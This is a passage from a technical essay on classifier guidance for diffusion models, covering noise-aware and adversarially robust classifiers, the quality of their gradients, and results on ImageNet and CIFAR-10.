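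They also claim that they could make the classifier guidance ten times stronger "without obtaining adversarial examples". But the images in their paper that best fit the description of adversarial examples came from the weaker guidance.

### From Bayes' rule to a shifted mean

Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a noisy image $x_t$ given a label $y$:

$$p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p(x_t)\, p(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

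Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image removes $p(y)$, which does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term on the right is the diffusion model's score function, and the second comes from the classifier. A diffusion model trained without labels (an unconditional model) can therefore generate images of a chosen class without being trained further.

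In practice, the diffusion model predicts a normal distribution for the next, slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Conditioning on the label multiplies that density by $p(y \mid x_{t-1})$, and the product is usually too hard to sample from. Dhariwal and Nichol replace the classifier's log-probability with a linear approximation around $\mu$, whose slope is the gradient $g$. Writing $x$ for $x_{t-1}$ and completing the square gives

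$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) + (x-\mu)^\top g = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g) + \text{const}$$

This is again a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, but its mean has moved by $\Sigma g$. With a guidance scale $s$ that multiplies the gradient, the update is

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\; \Sigma)$$

The fast gradient sign method uses the same kind of linear approximation. In classifier guidance, the approximation is accurate if the slope of the log-probability hardly changes over the distance that one step's noise covers.

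One sampling step then goes as follows:

1. The diffusion model takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the stage $t$, and computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.
2. The classifier takes the same image and stage, and computes the log-probability of the wanted label. Backpropagation turns this into the gradient $g$. (The derivation takes the gradient at $\mu$, but the published algorithm takes it at $x_t$, which is close by when steps are small.)
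3. The program adds $s\,\Sigma g$ to $\mu$.
4. It draws random noise with covariance $\Sigma$ and adds that too. The result is $x_{t-1}$, the input to the next step.

Suppose the noise in one pixel value has a variance of 0.0004, and so a standard deviation of 0.02, and the gradient is 5. At scale 1, the shift is $0.0004 \times 5 = 0.002$, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the gradient keeps its sign, 100 such shifts add up to 0.2. The noise has random signs, so over 100 steps it typically also adds up to $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$. At scale 10, the shifts would total 2, the whole range if pixel values run from −1 to 1. The diffusion model's own predictions would counteract a shift that large unless it led to a plausible image.

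The scale $s$ also acts as an exponent on the classifier's probability, because $s \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)^s$. If the classifier gives two equally plausible images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the sampler should favour the first by a factor of 1.8 at scale 1 and by a factor of $1.8^{10} \approx 357$ at scale 10. This holds separately at each noise level. A correction to *Guidance* notes that the scale modifies the distributions of noisy images, so the finished pictures don't necessarily follow the same formula.

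### Why the classifier has to train on noise

An ordinary classifier performs badly on the noisy images it receives during sampling. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained a small network on clean photographs of faces to predict the label "female". They then tested it on photographs with increasing noise, using the 400 noise levels of a diffusion model. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing before level 100. A person could probably still make out a face at that level, where their noise schedule keeps 88 per cent of the image's original contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1.

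Accuracy is only part of the problem, because guidance uses the gradient. Vaeth and colleagues took pairs of images at neighbouring noise levels, made from the same photograph and the same noise pattern, and measured how much the gradient changed relative to the change in the image:

$$S_g = \frac{\|\nabla f(x_t) - \nabla f(x_{t-1})\|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output before it becomes a probability. The value was much higher for the classifier trained on clean images than for one trained on noisy images. When the gradient changes direction from one step to the next, its changes to the image add up to little.

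The remedy is a noise-aware classifier. (Vaeth and colleagues call it "robust", a word better kept for classifiers trained on adversarial examples.) For each training photograph $x_0$, the training program picks a stage $t$ at random and adds the amount of noise that the diffusion model would have at that stage:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The classifier receives the noisy image, and in Dhariwal and Nichol's design the stage as well. Training then lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x_t)$ for the correct label. At the noisiest stages nothing is left to recognise, and the best possible answer is simply how common each class is.

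*GradCheck* (2024) compared a classifier trained on clean images with the same network trained on noisy ones. The first scored 99.2 per cent on clean images and 26.65 per cent on noisy images from all stages of diffusion. The second scored 64.1 per cent on the noisy images and still exceeded 99 per cent on clean ones. Neither could have scored near 100 per cent on the noisy images, because about a third of them had no perceptible structure.

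Dhariwal and Nichol built their classifier from the half of the diffusion network that shrinks the image, adding a layer that pools its output into class scores. They used random crops during training to reduce overfitting. For images of 256 × 256 pixels, the classifier had 54 million parameters and took 46 days of computing on one V100 graphics card, compared with 554 million parameters and 916 days for the diffusion model. Anyone who changes the set of labels or the noise schedule has to train a new classifier.

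### Results on ImageNet

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on an unconditional diffusion model and on a conditional one, which receives the class label as an input. They report FID, the Inception score, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region generated images occupy. Both measures use a trained network's features. The figures below are for images of 256 × 256 pixels.

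| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | none | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | none | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

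Guidance at scale 1 more than halved the conditional model's FID. The guided model also beat BigGAN-deep, the strongest GAN in the comparison, which had an FID of 6.95 and a recall of only 0.28. Scale 10 raised the Inception score and precision further, but recall fell to 0.32 and FID roughly doubled. Dhariwal and Nichol wanted to be able to trade variety for quality in this way. The best scale varied with image size, from 0.5 at 128 pixels to 4 at 512, so a scale is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was used with.

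With the unconditional model, by contrast, guidance at scale 1 made FID, the Inception score and precision worse than no guidance. By Bayes' rule, if the classifier and diffusion models were exact, an unconditional model guided at scale 1 would follow the same score function as an unguided conditional model. Its FID should therefore have been about 10.94, rather than the measured 33.03.

The same reasoning applies at high scales. Since $p(x \mid y)$ already contains one factor of $p(y \mid x)$, guiding a conditional model at scale $s$ should be equivalent to guiding an unconditional one at scale $s + 1$. The two rows for scale 10 correspond to total powers of 10 and 11, so their results should be similar, but the Inception score is 95 for the unconditional model and 284 for the conditional one. The diffusion models are imperfect too, but gaps this large suggest that the classifier's gradient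 carried much less usable information about the class than the conditional model had learned from the labels.

Ho and Salimans later objected that FID and the Inception score may overstate the benefits of classifier guidance, and another of Dhariwal and Nichol's metrics, sFID, gives some reason for caution. sFID is a version of FID computed from features that keep their positions in the image, so it is better for images with coherent overall structure. When the guidance scale for the unconditional model rose from 1 to 10, FID improved from 33.03 to 12.00, but sFID worsened from 6.99 to 10.40. Lost variety may have contributed, since it also raises sFID, but so could distorted layouts, and the published figures don't separate the two.

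### Half the probability and no corgi

In early experiments with unconditional models, Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier scale of 1. The classifier assigned the finished samples a probability of around 50 per cent for the intended class, but the samples "did not match the intended classes upon visual inspection". A larger scale fixed this and raised the classifier's probabilities to nearly 100 per cent. In their example of Pembroke Welsh corgis, the samples at scale 1 are not convincing, but those at scale 10 mostly are.

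With 1,000 classes, 50 per cent is 500 times the probability a uniform guess would give. An image with that score and no visible corgi is an adversarial image in the sense used here. The Inception score fell from 39.70 to 32.92 with guidance, which supports this reading because the Inception network wasn't used for steering. If the guidance had added real class content, or patterns that any ImageNet classifier responds to, Inception's predictions should have become more confident. The drop suggests that the gain in probability was specific to the steering classifier. However, the Inception score doesn't measure whether an image shows the requested class, and the 50 per cent figure may come from a different training run.

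The unconditional model's images were poor to begin with (FID 26.21), so people may have failed to recognise corgis partly because they could recognise very little in the images.

But making the gradient ten times stronger did produce corgis. A purely adversarial gradient should have raised the score without producing them, so the gradient must also have contained a component that pointed towards real class features, and something about the larger scale must have let that component take effect. Dhariwal and Nichol say the larger scale has a sharpening effect, concentrating samples on the images the classifier is most sure about. This explains why the pictures were better at scale 10, but not why they were bad at scale 1, where sampling should already have been correct.

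Part of the answer may be the way the gradient of a log-probability fades as the probability rises. With two classes,

$$\nabla \log p_y = (1 - p_y)\, \nabla (z_y - z_{\text{other}})$$

so the push halves once the classifier reaches 50 per cent, whatever it was responding to. Suppose the diffusion model's own pull balances a push of that size. At scale 1 the score then settles at 0.5. At scale 10 the same balance requires $10\,(1 - p_y) = 0.5$, which gives $p_y = 0.95$. That is close to the reported rise from 50 to nearly 100 per cent, but it says nothing about why the pictures changed.

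The timing of the guidance may explain that. The overall layout forms early, while the image is still very noisy and even a good classifier makes uncertain predictions, so its gradient is small. At scale 1, the early guidance may be too weak to turn the layout into a dog. The image becomes, say, a beach, and in the last steps the classifier's gradient can only add faint details that raise the beach's "corgi" score. At scale 10, the early guidance may be strong enough to settle the layout, after which the diffusion model completes a dog because that is the most plausible way to finish the image. If this is right, strong guidance in the early steps alone should produce corgis, and strong guidance in the late steps alone should produce more high-scoring beaches, but Dhariwal and Nichol did not run that test.

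"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" also tested a simpler way to sharpen a diffusion model's distribution, by scaling up its score function without a classifier. This produced smooth, blurry images with low precision and low recall. So sharpening alone does not explain the improvement at scale 10, which depended on the direction of the classifier's gradient.

The fresh noise that the sampler adds at every step may also help. It should have some of the same effect as the freshly drawn crops in the CLIP searches but, like them, it cannot remove a misleading gradient common to every version of the image.

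The claim about avoiding adversarial examples thus rests on people looking at samples and on improved metrics. This is decent evidence that a guidance scale of 10 produced images that really show corgis, but it can't rule out that the images also contain faint patterns that raise the classifier's score. Nobody scored the images for the intended class with a held-out classifier.

### Accurate labels with poor gradients

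Training a classifier on noisy images makes it accurate on them. Guidance also needs the classifier's gradients to point towards features people recognise, which accuracy doesn't guarantee.

A little arithmetic shows how faint patterns could survive noisy training. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose some pattern shifts each of them up or down by 2/255, the smallest storable step when values run from −1 to 1. At the noise level where Vaeth and colleagues' ordinary classifier was already guessing, a weighted sum matched to this pattern would rise by more than six times the standard deviation that the noise gives it:

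$$\frac{0.88 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \times \sqrt{196{,}608}}{0.48} \approx 6.4$$

The noise is about 60 times larger than the pattern at any one pixel, but it averages out over the image. This estimate leaves out the variation between photographs, which would make the pattern harder to detect, but a network may still detect a pattern that noise hides from a human viewer.

Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, measured the error in a classifier's gradient directly. They used two classes of points that form interlocking crescents in a plane, for which they could compute the true gradient. As they trained the classifier with cross-entropy alone, the cross-entropy fell but the gradient error grew. They averaged this error evenly over a region of the plane, including places with little data. Cross-entropy depends only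 on places with data, so the classifier could improve there while its gradient became less accurate elsewhere.

Their remedy trains the gradient itself. On a noisy image $\tilde x$ made from a clean image $x$ by adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the classifier's gradient and the diffusion model's score function $s(\tilde x)$ should together point, on average, back to the clean image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \nabla \log p(y \mid \tilde x) + s(\tilde x) - \frac{x - \tilde x}{\sigma^2} \right\|^2\right]$$

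They added this loss to the cross-entropy, which keeps training stable. On the crescents, the average gradient error fell from about 0.19 to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary guidance at scale 1 and at a larger scale with guidance by the new classifier. They also measured how well the generated images conveyed their class by training a fresh classifier on them and testing it on real images.

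| Guidance on CIFAR-10 | FID | Inception score | Accuracy of the fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, scale 1 | 4.10 | 9.08 | 0.38 |
| Cross-entropy, larger scale | 12.48 | 9.37 | 0.46 |
| Gradient-matched, scale 1 | 2.25 | 9.90 | 0.58 |

A larger scale made the class content clearer, as it had for the corgis, but better gradients helped more and did not reduce variety. This supports the view that the gradient was the problem at scale 1. Chao and colleagues also report that scaling raised the gradient error on the crescents to about 2.7. That figure is less informative than it seems because they compared the scaled gradient with the unscaled true gradient, so even a perfect gradient would show an error once scaled.

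### When low cross-entropy is enough

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, ask when a low loss does ensure a good gradient. They measure the loss by how far it exceeds the lowest possible value, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities $p_t(\cdot \mid x)$ and the classifier's $\hat p_t(\cdot \mid x)$. The guidance error is the average squared distance between the true gradient and the classifier's, taken over noisy images of the wanted class:

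$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_t(\cdot \mid y)}\left[\|\nabla \log p_t(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \hat p_t(y \mid x)\|^2\right]$$

Without further conditions, a low classifier loss does not ensure accurate guidance. A counterexample multiplies the true probability by a fine ripple along one coordinate, $1 + \delta \sin(n x_1)$. With $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, no probability changes by more than 0.1% of its value, but the slope of its logarithm changes by up to about $n\delta = 1$. In a test with 50 coordinates, increasing $n$ with $\delta = 1/n$ cut the divergence from about $2 \times 10^{-3}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the guidance error stayed at 0.34. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the divergence still fell, but the error rose from about 4 to about 300.

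Such a ripple may not spoil a picture. Its slope changes sign every 0.003 units at $n = 1000$, and in the earlier example one sampling step added noise of 0.02, so the false pushes would mostly cancel from step to step, like the crop-specific part of the CLIP gradient. An error that pushes the same way over a wide region is more dangerous for a sampler.

If the classifier is smooth enough, on the other hand, low loss does control the gradient. When the divergence at a noise level is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the guidance error is at most of the order of

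$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_t^2\, P(y)}$$

leaving out a constant and logarithmic terms. Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $P(y)$ is how common the label is. The guarantee has five conditions:

- The data lie in a bounded region, as pixel values do.
- The classifier's probability is twice differentiable, and the slope and total curvature of its logarithm stay within limits that the true probabilities also obey.
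- Tighter limits on slope and curvature hold for all but a small fraction of noisy images.
- The wanted label has a probability above zero.
- The divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2$ at every noise level used, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than $P(y)/\sqrt{2}$.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved in general. To halve the guaranteed error, one has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

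They acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet the third condition. The last condition is also hard to meet for ImageNet. With 1,000 equally common classes, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.0007, so the divergence must be below $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which no real ImageNet classifier is likely to reach. Even if one did, the bound on the guidance error, with the unknown constant set to 1, would be about $0.7\,d/\sigma_t^2$. This is comparable to the largest average squared length that the diffusion model's own score function can have. Their bound on the error of the final samples also grows with the guidance scale $s$, because it contains the factor $1/P(y)^s$, which is $10^{30}$ for one class in 1,000 at scale 10. The theory therefore explains which property of a classifier matters, but it can't guarantee that the guidance that produced the corgis was accurate.

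It also measures errors on noisy versions of real images. Strong guidance can take the sampler to images unlike any of these, where neither the training loss nor the theorem restricts the gradient. Adversarial images are most likely to arise there.

Their small-scale experiments support the role of smoothness. For a mixture of two normal distributions in 50 dimensions, fitted with a smooth model, the divergence and the guidance error both fell as the sample grew from 200 to 5,000. On the MNIST digits, they trained two noise-aware networks that differed only in their activation functions, the curves that each unit applies to its input. One network used smooth curves and the other used curves with sharp corners. The smooth network had an accuracy of 86.7 per cent and a cross-entropy of 0.4013, compared with 86.1 per cent and 0.4018 for the other. It also had smaller gradients and less curvature,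 and a held-out classifier trained on clean digits recognised the intended digit in more of the images that the smooth network had guided.

This is good evidence that two classifiers with equal accuracy can differ as guides, but digits are an easy case. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier probably used smooth activation functions, because the diffusion network it was built from did, and it still gave "corgi" a probability of one half on images where people couldn't see one. Smooth activations don't stop a network from learning faint patterns. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) proposes training the classifier on adversarial examples so that it relies less on such patterns.

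## Guiding diffusion with an adversarially trained classifier

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad propose guiding diffusion with an adversarially trained classifier. They blame an ordinary classifier's unreliable gradients on how it is trained, because cross-entropy doesn't directly measure how the classifier's probabilities change when the image changes.

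They support this with a proof from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Take any classifier, choose any function $g(x)$ of the image, and add it to every logit. The extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_y(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_y(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}} = p(y \mid x)$$

The new classifier has the same probabilities as the old one, and so the same loss and accuracy. But the gradient of each logit has changed by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

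Unfortunately, this is the wrong gradient. Guidance follows the log-probability, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla z_y - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient changes nothing here, because the probabilities $p_k$ sum to one. Srinivas and Fleuret state this, but Kawar and colleagues omit it when they reproduce the proof.

A second construction, in an appendix to the original paper, does apply to guidance. It adds a fine ripple $a \sin(mx)$ to the loss, similar to the one in Sahu and colleagues' counterexample. The ripple changes the loss by at most $a$, but it can change the slope by any amount if $m$ is large enough. So a weaker version of the diagnosis still holds, namely that nearly identical losses can have very different gradients.

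### Similar accuracy, different pictures

Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether real classifiers differ this much. They trained four copies of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, and another with a penalty on the length of the logit gradient. In the other two, an extra loss term pulled the logit gradients towards the score function of the photographs in one network and pushed them away from it in the other. They then started from random inputs, followed each network's gradient uphill for a chosen class, and used an independently trained classifier to label the results.

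| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images the held-out classifier recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Gradients pulled towards the score function | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradients pushed away from it | 74.87 | 16.40 |

The second and fourth networks differ by less than two points in accuracy, but the held-out classifier recognised five times as many of the second network's images as of the fourth's. This isn't quite a test of guidance, because none of the images looked realistic and the search maximised the logit instead of the log-probability. It is still some of the clearest evidence that a classifier's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it will guide. It also suggests that small gradients help, and these are roughly what adversarial training produces.

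### Training on the worst nearby image

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst image within a small distance $\epsilon$ of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the classifier and the outer minimisation trains the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual recipe, which Madry and co-workers published in 2018, approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

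1. Start with no perturbation, $\delta = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ a short distance along that gradient, so that the loss rises.
4. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on $x + \delta$, keeping the correct label.

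An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the same steps to lower the loss for that label instead. Someone using a classifier to draw a picture also lowers the loss for a chosen label, usually with a much larger radius.

If the gradient is nearly constant within the radius, the inner maximum has a simple form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y) \approx \mathcal{L}(x, y) + \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\|$$

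Adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the length of the gradient. If thousands of tiny coordinated changes to the image can change a network's answer, the gradient is long and the penalty is high. To keep the penalty low, the network has to rely on features that only a large change to the image can create or remove, and people tend to notice large changes.

Kawar and colleagues make the stronger claim that any tampering with the gradient must also change the training loss, because the attack depends on the gradient. That doesn't follow for either construction above. Adding $g$ to every logit leaves the loss gradient, and therefore the attack, unchanged. A ripple of height $a$ can't change the worst-case loss by more than $a$, however steep it is. Adversarial training does penalise slopes that continue in one direction far enough to raise the loss substantially within the radius.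 Fortunately, those are also the slopes that can harm a sampler most.

### Gradients that resemble features

Tsipras and co-workers noticed that when they changed images to make a robust classifier give a wrong answer, the changes looked like features of the wrong class. The gradient of a robust classifier highlights things that people associate with the label, whereas an ordinary classifier's gradient mostly looks like noise. This useful side effect of adversarial training is called perceptually aligned gradients.

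Researchers don't agree on why. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis with mildly robust classifiers, mentions two proposals. One is that adversarial training makes the network learn more high-level features, and the other is a conjecture that it keeps gradients closer to the set of natural images. Srinivas and Fleuret's view is close to the second, since they suspect that adversarial training and matching the score function have similar effects.

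Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the side effect into a way of making pictures with no generator. They trained a standard ResNet-50 adversarially on ImageNet. To draw class $y$, they took a blurry random starting image $x_0$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the class's photographs, and ran PGD towards the label:

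$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\| \leq \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

An ordinary classifier would reach a very low loss through changes to the image that nobody could interpret. The adversarially trained classifier produced recognisable animals and objects, and the samples shown were chosen at random. The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned rough sketches into more realistic animals.

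The metrics are harder to interpret. On ImageNet these images, made using only a classifier, had a better Inception score than those of BigGAN, the best GAN of the day (259.0 compared with 233.1, and 331.9 for real photographs). But their FID was nearly five times worse (36.0 compared with 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their samples are "essentially adversarial examples", which transfer to Inception and make it overconfident.

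That explanation is plausible, though Kawar and colleagues didn't test it, and it matters for the later work. They argue that guidance from a robust classifier can't be adversarial to quality metrics, because its gradients show features people recognise. But an image can show a recognisable dog and still have exaggerated dog features that raise another classifier's confidence above what it would have for a photograph, so robust training doesn't make that confidence a reliable measure of quality.

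Santurkar and colleagues also found a failure unrelated to faint noise. They trained robust classifiers to separate horses from zebras, intending to turn one into the other. Some of these classifiers, trained against perturbations with a limit on each pixel, relied on the background instead of the animal, so the method didn't work as intended. A background feature such as grass is also robust if most of the horses in the data stand on it.

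### Adding noise before the attack

An existing robust classifier is unsuitable for guiding diffusion because it was never trained on the noisy images that occur in the middle of sampling. Kawar and colleagues therefore combined noise-aware training with adversarial training. They added noise to each image, ran PGD on the noisy image, and trained the classifier to predict the correct label from the attacked version.

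They limited the perturbation to a length of 0.5, with steps of 0.083 and at most seven steps. That is a very small perturbation. An image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and if the change were spread evenly each would move by

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{49{,}152}} \approx 0.0023$$

which is less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. The limit is the same at every noise level, even where the random noise is hundreds of times longer.

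The attack stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong. The paper reports that without this rule, full attacks on very noisy images can overwhelm the classifier early in training. At first the classifier misclassifies almost every image even before an attack, so it trains mostly on unattacked images. The attacks get longer as it improves.

As a result, the classifier must get very little adversarial training at the noisiest stages, though they don't discuss this. With 1,000 classes and hardly any visible structure, it is nearly always wrong already, so the attack never starts. Most of the robustness should therefore come at the nearly clean stages. That may be fine if the previous section's explanation of the missing corgis is right, since faint high-scoring details would enter the picture in the last few steps.

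### Pushing a photograph towards a class

The most direct comparison of the two classifiers does not use the diffusion model. Kawar and colleagues started with ordinary photographs at $t = 0$, chose a different target class for each, and used seven steps of PGD to raise that class's probability. They allowed changes of up to length 100, which is easy to see. It is 200 times the training radius and averages about 0.45 per pixel value.

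Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier covered the photographs with noise-like patterns. With the robust classifier, the results contained less of this noise and looked more like the target class. In plots of the gradients for several photographs at several noise levels, the robust classifier's gradients highlighted the parts of the image that belong to the labelled object, while the ordinary classifier's were much noisier.

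This is a good test of whether a classifier's gradient is adversarial, because no generator corrects the changes it makes to the image. The effect also extends far beyond the perturbations used in training, which is encouraging. But the evidence is a handful of pictures, and nobody scored them with a held-out classifier.

The ordinary classifier in this comparison was noise-aware. Kawar and colleagues acknowledge that training on random noise already makes gradients somewhat easier to interpret, but such training evidently wasn't enough on its own.

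### Guidance on ImageNet

The main experiment used Dhariwal and Nichol's conditional diffusion model for 128 × 128 images, with 250 steps per image, to generate 50,000 images, 50 for each class. It compared no guidance, guidance by the ordinary classifier and guidance by a robust one with the same architecture. The scale $s$ multiplies the classifier's gradient. Each classifier ran at the scale that gave its best results, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one.

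| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier, $s = 0.5$ | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, $s = 1$ | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Replacing the ordinary classifier with the robust one improved FID by 0.12, compared with 2.94 from adding guidance. Precision rose and recall fell. Stronger guidance could explain part of this change but not all of it, because in a sweep over scales, the robust classifier had both higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53) when both classifiers were at scale 1. It therefore offered a better trade-off between quality and variety.

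On CIFAR-10 the gain almost disappears. The unguided model had an FID of 7.67, the ordinary classifier lowered it to 7.62 at its best scale, and the robust classifier lowered it to 7.58. Changing the size and type of the training perturbations made little difference, with every version scoring between 7.60 and 7.67. Each figure comes from 10,000 images, and differences this small may be partly chance.

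The robust classifier worked best at scale 1, the value that appears in Bayes' rule, and Kawar and colleagues also see this as support for their method. This isn't convincing, because their diffusion model was already conditioned on the class, so with exact networks Bayes' rule would imply no guidance. Also, on CIFAR-10 both classifiers worked best at a scale of 0.125.

For the human test, they drew 200 class labels and made two images for each from the same random seed, one with the robust classifier and one with the ordinary classifier. Participants saw the label and both images in random order and chose which was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", or said the two were the same. Each pair received 19 to 36 answers. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4 per cent favoured the robust classifier and 32.4 per cent the ordinary one. Among participants who chose a side, a majority preferred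 the robust classifier's image in 61.5 per cent of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5 per cent.

People preferred the robust classifier's images by a small but statistically significant margin, about 55 to 45 among answers that stated a preference. In some pairs the ordinary classifier's image was better, mostly in lighting, saturation or focus.

It's not clear that any of this measures adversarial images. The survey question combined realism with fit to the label, and the conditional diffusion model would probably have generated the right class without any classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol used an *unconditional* model, so the classifier was the only source of class information, when they found images that scored high as corgis but didn't look like them. Kawar and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment at scale 1 with a robust classifier, which would have been a much sharper test.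 If corgis had appeared, it would have been hard to explain them by anything except the better gradient.

### Costs and limits

Adversarial training can take about eight times as much computation per update as ordinary training, because up to seven attack steps come before each update of the weights and each step needs its own forward and backward pass. Early stopping reduces this somewhat. Kawar and colleagues ran 240,000 updates on two A40 graphics cards but don't give the total time. Sampling takes no more computation than before, since the architecture is the same.

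Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate. Santurkar and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of only 45 per cent on ImageNet, compared with roughly 75 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Kawar and colleagues give no accuracy for theirs. This loss may not matter much for guidance, and Santurkar and colleagues remark that their classifier produced good images of 1,000 classes despite it. It should matter more for classes that differ in fine detail, such as two breeds of terrier, because adversarial training may discourage the use of features that separate them.

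Adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy less when the perturbations are kept smaller. *MAGIC* uses a classifier trained with a low perturbation limit, which it calls quasi-robust. This classifier keeps high accuracy and can still be used to synthesise images. Raising the limit makes its gradients more structured but lowers its accuracy, so whoever trains the classifier can choose the balance between the two.

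A more basic limit is that adversarial training may not make a classifier robust to perturbations it wasn't trained on. Here the training perturbations have a length of at most 0.5, while a sampler can move an image much further over 250 steps. The training does not prevent the classifier from giving a high score to a field of fur or the wrong background, because these are far from any photograph of the right animal. The results of pushing photographs towards other classes suggest that the benefits extend well past the training radius, though no theorem guarantees this.

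### Correcting flows with a two-way classifier

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, use a robust classifier for a different purpose. Their generator is a flow model, a relative of diffusion models that turns random noise into an image along a smooth path, without adding more noise along the way. The path is at least approximately reversible, so they run the flow backwards from real photographs and save the intermediate states. Running it forwards from any of those states should lead back to a real photograph. When the flow starts from fresh random noise instead, its intermediate states are slightly different, because the model is imperfect.

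The classifier receives a state and its time and predicts whether the state came from a photograph. During generation, the gradient of the log-probability that it did moves the sample towards states that lead to better images. This guidance uses no class label, but it carries the same risk as guidance that does, because a faint pattern could raise the probability without improving the picture. Since the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1, the correction would then stop before it had improved the image.

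They train the classifier against PGD attacks, citing the earlier work on robust guidance as the reason. They also add a loss term for the gradient's direction. The program adds a little noise to a state that came from a photograph, and the term rewards the classifier if its gradient points back towards the original state. Chao and colleagues' gradient-matching loss had a similar aim.

Removing each part in turn gives the most direct evidence so far that adversarial training affects sampling. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and further corrections improved FID only inconsistently. Without the direction term, the gradients were small and further corrections didn't help, so robustness alone was not enough here.

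The benefit looks smaller when the uncorrected flow gets the same amount of computation. These are results on CIFAR-10 for one of the two flow models they tried, where each classifier correction counts as two network evaluations:

| Method | Network evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Flow alone | 40 | 4.34 |
| Flow alone | 52 | 3.59 |
| Flow alone | 60 | 3.47 |
| One classifier correction | 42 | 3.57 |
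| Five classifier corrections | 50 | 3.47 |
| Eleven classifier corrections | 62 | 3.48 |
| One score-model correction | 41 | 3.45 |
| Three score-model corrections | 43 | 3.38 |

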